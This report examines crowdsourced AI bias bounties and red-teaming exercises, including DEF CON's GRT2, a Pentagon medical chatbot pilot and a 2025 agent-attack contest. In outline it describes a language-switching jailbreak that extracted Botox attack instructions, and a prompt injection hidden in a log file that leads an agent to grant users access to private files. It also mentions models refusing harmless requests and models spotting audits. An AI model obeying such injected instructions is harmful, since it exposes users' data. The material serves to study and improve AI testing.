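Repeating the test gives the same result for all three models, although only the last is biased against pregnancy. A real model would probably fall somewhere in between. If it chose the pregnant officer 41 times in 100 when 60 was expected, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The standard deviation is √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9, so a result of 41 or lower would occur by chance roughly once in 10,000 such tests, while a result of 55 would not be unusual.

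The tester also has to report every attempt. Someone who tests 20 attributes at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance should expect about one apparent bias even in a fair model. A bounty makes this worse because it pays only for attempts that look biased. Some of Hoodlet's 150 reports may have included proper comparisons, but Hoodlet hasn't published the data.

### The same test on newer models

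In a later controlled comparison, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan gave 14 LLMs pairs of job applications that were identical except for a typically Black or white name. The models judged each application separately, so order could not affect the result. Of 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 and only the Black-named applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine significantly favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap.

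In a sample of 100 pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo's rates would produce about four decisions for the white name alone and two for the Black name alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A person typing into a chat window can find crude discrimination, such as the model's treatment of pregnant women, but will usually miss a two-point gap. Across thousands of real applicants, that gap could still deprive many people of an interview.

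Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in later training caused the reversal. If they are right, developers can shift a bias without curating all the original data, though they can also overshoot. But the evidence for a general trend is weak because the study included only one model from 2023.

Order affects LLMs' choices as much as the test above assumes. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) asked four LLMs to choose among four résumés in all 24 possible orders. The strongest résumé did best when it came last. When the models compared only two résumés, two of the four picked the stronger one less than half the time if it came first.

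The same researchers also varied applicants' surnames to test for caste bias in India. They found no significant overall effect, but some individual scores differed widely. One model gave 55 points to an applicant named Pooja Nadar, whose surname suggests a protected caste or tribe, and 78 to a Pooja Duraisamy with the same qualifications. Another model favored the protected surname, giving Sneha Yadav 78 points and Sneha Jha 55. A bounty hunter who found only the first pair would have a persuasive report of caste discrimination. A reviewer could repeat the prompt, get the same scores and still be wrong to conclude that the models generally disfavored such surnames.

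A model may recognize even a careful comparison as a test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant demographic effect after they corrected for the number of tests. Being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic difference they measured. But the models almost always recognized an obvious audit, and declared a tie whenever two applications had the same content. Using records that differ in a single word makes an experiment clean but easy for a model to notice. Testers therefore need some realistic variation between records, which they can balance by swapping the attribute among them.

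### Flaw reports at DEF CON 2024

The second Generative Red Team challenge (GRT2), in August 2024, had the same problem of telling a single bad answer from a pattern. Participants tested OLMo, an open LLM from the Allen Institute for AI, running with WildGuard, a separate model meant to block harmful requests and answers. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) reports that 495 participants prepared 200 flaw reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

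In a flaw report, a participant argues, with evidence, that a model systematically departs from its documentation. At GRT2, participants tested OLMo against its model card, which described the model's purpose and performance. The organizers had deliberately filled the card with claims the model could not meet. One was that OLMo would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about minority groups, according to Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's CSET who won the prize for best single submission. That claim allowed the model to answer up to one in twenty such questions, so a single toxic answer did not disprove it. A participant had to show that the true refusal rate was below 95%.

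This avoids some arguments over what counts as bias, because the developer has stated in advance what the model should do. But a report is limited by the claim it tests, and a developer that publishes only an average has made no claim about particular groups. Shea-Blymyer asks whether a model that refuses 95% of toxic questions overall, but only 90% of those about left-handed people, needs a new model card.

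AI Village's *Rubric* graded reports in three categories. Significance measured whether the behavior violated the model card. Consistency compared the behavior with published tests, and reports that contradicted those tests had to meet a higher standard of proof. Evidence covered how the participant chose the prompts, what changes they made and how many results they collected. The system also recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide attempts in which the model behaved well.

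Judging a report was like reviewing a short scientific paper. The judges came from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, a safety research organization. They returned most reports at the first check, usually because the participant had demonstrated one example of a known problem. To keep people interested, the judges introduced bounties of $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw.

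The smaller bounty encouraged participants to produce jailbreaks in bulk, and by the end of the first day the judges had stopped paying $50 for them. One security engineer was annoyed first by the demand for more evidence and then by this change, but learned to write systematic reports. The engineer won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus, and left with $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues think the engineer would have given up without the early $50 payments. They recommend keeping a small reward for single examples but limiting how many a person can claim.

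Shea-Blymyer also began with a jailbreak, switching between Japanese, a Python program and Korean to get instructions for an attack with Botox. On the second day, the organizers required reports in English because the judges had trouble grading other languages. This excluded failures that only speakers of other languages would notice, like those a German speaker had found at the 2023 event.

Shea-Blymyer then asked OLMo for help with laws that do not exist. When asked to summarize an "AI Sanitation Bill" in Nevada, the model gave a bill number and a description. The judges wanted 20 different prompts, so Shea-Blymyer added 12 to the original eight. The report won because it showed that the model was unsuitable for a whole category of work.

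The organizers responded by adding a sentence to the model card warning that the model might accidentally give professional advice and could not replace a qualified professional. McGregor and colleagues argue that this makes responsible users substantially less likely to repeat the mistake of lawyers who filed invented precedents. That seems optimistic, since a lawyer who doesn't check a citation is unlikely to read a model card. Other documentation for OLMo already ruled out legal advice, but the participants had not seen it. The added sentence corrected an omission in a document written for the contest, but the organizers did not immediately fix the weakness that the finding exposed in the model. They expected later versions of OLMo and WildGuard to benefit from the reports.

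Some failures came from how the organizers had connected the two models. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it instructed OLMo to refuse rather than blocking the answer itself, and OLMo did not always refuse. Participants could not see this arrangement, so they could not tell which component had failed.

### Security and bias bounties compared

The table sets the Pentagon's security bounties beside its bias bounty, with GRT2 where it used a different method.

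| | Security bounty | Bias bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Listed websites and systems | A model's answers to invented but realistic tasks |
| Authorization | Legal consent to use certain techniques on certain systems | Registration for a chat window that the organizers provide |
| Valid finding | A reviewer repeats the steps and the attack works | A reviewer agrees that the output is biased; GRT2 wanted evidence of a pattern |
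| Duplicates | Two reports describe the same hole, and the first reporter gets the bounty | The same stereotype can appear in many different tasks, so reviewers must decide how similar is too similar |
| Severity | What an attacker could do, and to which data | Who suffers, how badly and how often; Bugcrowd and ConductorAI sometimes disagreed |
| Repair | Staff change the software and repeat the attack | Developers retrain the model, add filters or restrict its use, then test many prompts again; GRT2's judges changed the documentation |

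The largest practical difference between the bias bounties and Hack the Pentagon is in triage. About 12% of the reports to Hack the Pentagon in 2016 were valid and unique, and reviewers could reject the rest by trying the attack or finding an earlier report. In a bias bounty, a reviewer who reproduces a model's answer exactly must still decide whether it shows bias.

### Documented links to the earlier programs

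The strongest link between Hack the Pentagon and the bias bounty is the DDS, which started Hack the Pentagon and advised on the bias bounty. Bugcrowd also worked on both. It announced a contract to expand Hack the Pentagon to sensitive internal systems, and it had been running the CDAO's year-long security bounty for about six weeks when the bias bounty opened. Edwards reported in *CDAO Issues Industry Call for AI Bias Bounty Program* (2023) that the CDAO also asked bidders about their experience with bug or bias bounties. But the launch release does not mention Hack the Pentagon, and DefenseScoop and Nextgov made that comparison themselves.

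The release also names BiasBounty.AI as a partner, which links the Pentagon's bounties to Twitter's. According to OECD OPSI's *Algorithmic Bias Bounties*, BiasBounty.AI was the website of Bias Buccaneers, a nonprofit that Rumman Chowdhury and Jutta Williams, two organizers of the Twitter contest, helped found. The release doesn't explain what BiasBounty.AI did for the Pentagon, and ConductorAI and Bugcrowd handled the scoring in the first bounty.

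The connection to the 2023 Generative Red Team challenge is weaker. Craig Martell, then head of the CDAO, told the DEF CON audience that August, "I need hackers everywhere to tell us how this stuff breaks," VentureBeat reported. But the CDAO had already asked for bidders in July, so the challenge's results could not have prompted the bias bounty. The CDAO may have taken the idea from the organizers' announcement of the challenge in May, but no known document shows that it did. Bugcrowd, which handled the reports and payments at GRT2, is the only documented link between GRT2 and the Pentagon's bounty.

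## The military medicine pilot and the programs since 2025

The next known CAIRT exercise, in the fall of 2024, was closed to the public. The CDAO had military medical staff test LLMs for two possible uses, summarizing clinical notes and answering medical questions. Humane Intelligence ran the exercise with the Defense Health Agency and the office that manages the military's health record systems. Matthew Johnson, who headed the CDAO's Responsible AI Division, led it for the department, according to the Defense One article *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services*.

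### How the pilot worked

More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the armed services took part, according to the department's release of 2 January 2025. A department spokesperson described the procedure in DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’*. The organizers announced the exercise and invited staff who expressed interest. Participants then acted out realistic situations with the chatbots, such as summarizing a patient's record or seeking clinical advice, using fictional cases instead of real patient data. They compared three popular models without being told their names.

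The participants produced over 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases. The spokesperson told DefenseScoop that some of the biases related to demographics, but the department would not share much more about them. It also declined to name the three models, explaining that the organizers had masked them "to prevent bias and ensure data anonymity during the evaluation". Masking stops participants' opinions of a company from affecting the results, but it doesn't justify withholding the names after the test.

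Clinicians can recognize errors that the public would miss. A doctor who wrote the fictional case knows if its summary should mention a drug allergy, but someone who hasn't seen the original note may not notice the omission. The department's list of participants doesn't mention patients, who might notice other problems, such as advice that is easy to misunderstand. The volunteers may also have been more interested in AI than their colleagues. The spokesperson said the team had designed the exercise to minimize selection bias, but didn't explain how.

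In Hack the Pentagon, a valid report led to a repair, but the medical pilot had no working product to repair because the department had not yet adopted chatbots for either job. The CDAO promised benchmark datasets for evaluating future vendors and a playbook to help other parts of the department run their own exercises. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a method for scoring the answers. If a clinician finds that a model recommends weaker pain relief for a fictional woman than for a man with the same symptoms, the organizers can save both versions of the case, specify that the advice should match, and run the pair on every model a vendor offers. The finding stays useful after the original model is obsolete, provided doctors agree that the two patients should get the same treatment.

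*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* describes a similar exercise outside the military. Each table had at least one clinician and one computer scientist. The clinicians suggested ethically difficult medical scenarios, and the technical participants knew ways to test a model's limits. The organizers supplied clinical notes so that participants didn't have to invent a patient for every question, and they later released the prompts with their annotations. Outsiders can therefore dispute individual judgments, which they can't do with the Pentagon's 800 findings.

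### Interpreting the 800 findings

The total works out to about four findings per participant, compared with about 1.2 accepted conversations per participant at DEF CON in 2023. DEF CON participants had 50 minutes each, and graders rejected more than half of what they submitted. The department has not said how long its clinicians worked or whether anyone checked their findings, which it describes only as "potential", so the higher rate doesn't show that the models were worse at medicine.

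It has not published the number of attempts either. If participants tried 4,000 prompts, 800 findings would mean that one prompt in five exposed a possible problem, but the rate would be only one in 50 if they tried 40,000. Results from Gray Swan's 2025 contest, run with Britain's AI Security Institute, show how misleading a count alone can be. The table gives results for four of the contest's 22 models.

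| Model | Successful attacks | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 349 | 13,958 | 2.50% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Thinking) | 1,613 | 110,089 | 1.47% |
| GPT-4o | 2,415 | 100,109 | 2.41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4,951 | 76,228 | 6.49% |

The o3 model had the fewest failures, but it joined the contest late and participants had less time to attack it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more than four times as many failures as o3 but a lower failure rate. The Pentagon's total combines three models, so it doesn't show whether they performed about equally or one caused most of the findings, which a hospital choosing between them would need to know.

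Severity matters at least as much, but the total gives the same weight to a wrong dose, which can kill a patient, and a clumsy sentence in a summary, which wastes a few seconds of a doctor's time. The department has not published a severity scale, separated biases from other weaknesses, or separated findings about the summaries from those about the medical advice.

The instructions participants receive can also change the count. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewrote instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions for *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They had the same AI attacker follow each version against five models, for 22,500 attacks in all. More attacks succeeded when the instructions included examples of harm, and fewer when they defined the harm. Very general and very specific descriptions of the risk both worked better than moderately specific ones.

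Feffer and colleagues argue that results can't be interpreted without the instructions that produced them. I think this is too strong for individual findings, because an answer can be dangerous regardless of why someone asked the question. The warning is fair for total counts of findings, though clinicians may not respond to wording as an AI attacker would. The Pentagon has described its instructions only in outline.

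### The second bounty promised in January 2024

Nextgov reported that the CDAO had promised a second bias bounty, but the medical pilot doesn't match that description well. Its participants were invited staff. The department's release doesn't call the pilot the second bounty, and it mentions a financial bounty only for the spring exercise.

The CDAO may have planned the second bounty for BiasBounty.AI and then turned it into the pilot. MeriTalk listed two partners for the pair of bounties, ConductorAI-Bugcrowd and BiasBounty.AI, and ConductorAI-Bugcrowd ran the first. The nonprofit behind BiasBounty.AI shared two founders, Rumman Chowdhury and Jutta Williams, with Humane Intelligence. No known document confirms this change of plan, so the promised bounty is best treated as unaccounted for.

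### The playbook and the datasets

As of December 2026, neither the playbook nor the benchmark datasets appear to be public, and there is no public record of another CAIRT exercise. Posts on the CDAO blog through August 2025 don't cover the program either. The department may still have used the playbook and datasets internally. The playbook was for its own staff, and a vendor that has seen a benchmark's questions can train a model to answer them, which is a good reason to keep the datasets secret. Publishing a table of results for each model would not have carried the same risk.

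An outside policy memo suggests that the datasets had not become a department-wide standard by 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the department lacks standardized, enforceable benchmarks for AI safety and that its pilots are too ad hoc. It recommends testing models before the department buys them and keeping the benchmarks in a central collection under the CDAO. The medical datasets would fit well in such a collection. But the memo's author, a fellow in a program for people developing policy ideas, might not know about tests the department did not make public.

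Between 31 October and 11 December 2025, the Defense Health Agency ran a limited release of an AI tool that records and analyzes conversations, bringing military medicine closer to one of the uses in the pilot. It is unclear whether the agency tested the tool with the pilot's datasets.

### Resignations and reorganization

The DDS lost nearly all of its staff in spring 2025. Eleven of its 14 employees planned to accept the Trump administration's deferred resignation offer by the end of April, according to TechRadar's *The entire Pentagon defense technology team is resigning*, which draws on Politico's reporting. The director, Jennifer Hay, planned to leave by 1 May, and the other two also planned to resign. They blamed pressure from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting effort. "Either we die quickly or we die slowly," Hay said. The account was based on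 internal emails and interviews with Hay and three colleagues, according to GigaLaw's *U.S. Defense Digital Service Shutting Down Amid Pressure from DOGE*.

The team also had older problems, including infighting and hiring freezes, but every employee said they would have stayed if not for DOGE. The CDAO, which already housed the DDS, was due to absorb their work, so the main loss was the people who knew how to run the programs.

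DC3 runs the Vulnerability Disclosure Program, which was still receiving reports in 2026, so TechRadar's headline warning of a "huge risk of cyberattacks" was an exaggeration for that program. The bounties were more at risk because the DDS had helped run them.

Other parts of the CDAO were losing staff too. DefenseScoop's *CDAO’s future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* listed the acting deputy for acquisition and assurance among those who had left. One official described the organization as "clearly in crisis", while another said many of the changes were meant to match staff to the office's functions. In August 2025 the department put the CDAO under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The CDAO's chief, Douglas Matty, left that December after about eight months, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon AI chief departing to work on Golden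 Dome effort* (2025).

Michael gave a different explanation for the departures, telling DefenseScoop that good engineers had left because the office "wasn't moving to capability", and that private companies paid too well for the Pentagon to replace them easily. That may be true of some people who left the CDAO, but it is less convincing for the DDS, whose employees gave their own reasons before Michael arrived in May.

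The reorganization makes it hard to tell who is now responsible for testing. The CDAO's organization chart from February 2025 included a deputy for acquisition and assurance (CDAO, 2025). Its website in 2026 lists deputies for warfighting, intelligence, enterprise and policy, but none for assurance, though someone may do the same work under another title. Johnson's division "leads Frontier AI Red Teaming for the Department", according to a biography from the National Cryptologic Foundation. The biography uses the name Department of War, which the administration adopted in 2025, so the division evidently kept that role after the spring departures. The biography doesn't specify whether the red-teaming involves a crowd.

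### Testing for GenAI.mil

While these changes were under way, the department gave chatbots to most of its workforce. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a portal for commercial AI models, with Google's Gemini. It added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The portal is available to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The Pentagon's top AI officer said over 2 million people had used it in a single week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026).

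Public accounts of how the department tested these products mostly concern security. Work on the military version of ChatGPT began in February 2026. For such a model, the Defense Information Systems Agency builds a separate computing environment, and the National Security Agency looks for ways for attackers to get in or the model to get out. A former defense official called the process "arduous" in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). ChatGPT and Grok received clearance at Impact Level 5, which allows them to handle sensitive unclassified data.

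That clearance concerns where the data is stored and who can access it. A model can meet the standard and still produce promotion recommendations that favor male officers. The Department of War announced ChatGPT's clearance in its launch release but did not mention tests for bias or accuracy. The department may still have run such tests, since press releases often leave out technical work. They would be relevant because the department expects staff to use ChatGPT for planning, policy and administration, which are close to the tasks participants tried in the 2024 bias bounty.

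The CDAO listed seven main projects in 2026, including GenAI.mil, and none is a crowdsourced testing program. Ender's Foundry sounds the closest, since Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) describes it as an effort to speed up "AI-enabled simulation and testing". The CDAO presents it as a way to stay ahead of adversaries that use AI, so its purpose differs from finding bias in an office chatbot. The office still offers a toolkit for checking generative AI, linked from CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*, but its separate page on *AI Assurance* contained only the words "Coming Soon" in May 2026.

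Some critics believe the department has put speed ahead of testing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the decision to halve the office that oversees operational testing of military systems "speaks for itself", according to the institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. The cut is evidence of the department's priorities, but it doesn't show how thoroughly anyone tested the models on GenAI.mil.

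### Public contests and automated reports

Crowdsourced testing continued outside the Pentagon. The 2025 Gray Swan contest lasted about a month and paid $171,800 to 161 participants. They tried to make AI agents, which can use software tools as well as write text, carry out 44 forbidden behaviors. In an indirect attack, for example, a participant could hide an instruction in a log file and ask the agent to analyze the file. The agent might then give every user access to private files. The contest also gave prizes for finding models that refused harmless requests.

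Gray Swan used automated judges to handle the volume, and staff at the AI Security Institute reviewed appeals. The organizers hid the models' names during the contest but published 15 of them afterwards, along with each model's success rate. Sponsoring AI companies received the full set of attacks so that they could build tests for their next models, much as the CDAO had planned to do with its clinicians' findings. The five leading participants tied at 924 distinct successes, which equals 44 behaviors on 21 models, so they had probably elicited every behavior from every model.

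Attackers can automate their work too. In the experiment by Feffer and colleagues, one AI model wrote the attacks and another judged whether they had succeeded. Someone using similar tools in a bug bounty could submit more reports in a day than the 1,189 Hack the Pentagon received in 24 days. Paying only for valid findings would not discourage this, because the reports would take almost no effort to write. Reviewers would still have to check them. A security program can require a working attack and have software run it. Software that checked bias reports would also have to decide whether an answer was biased, and the human reviewers disagreed about that in 2024.
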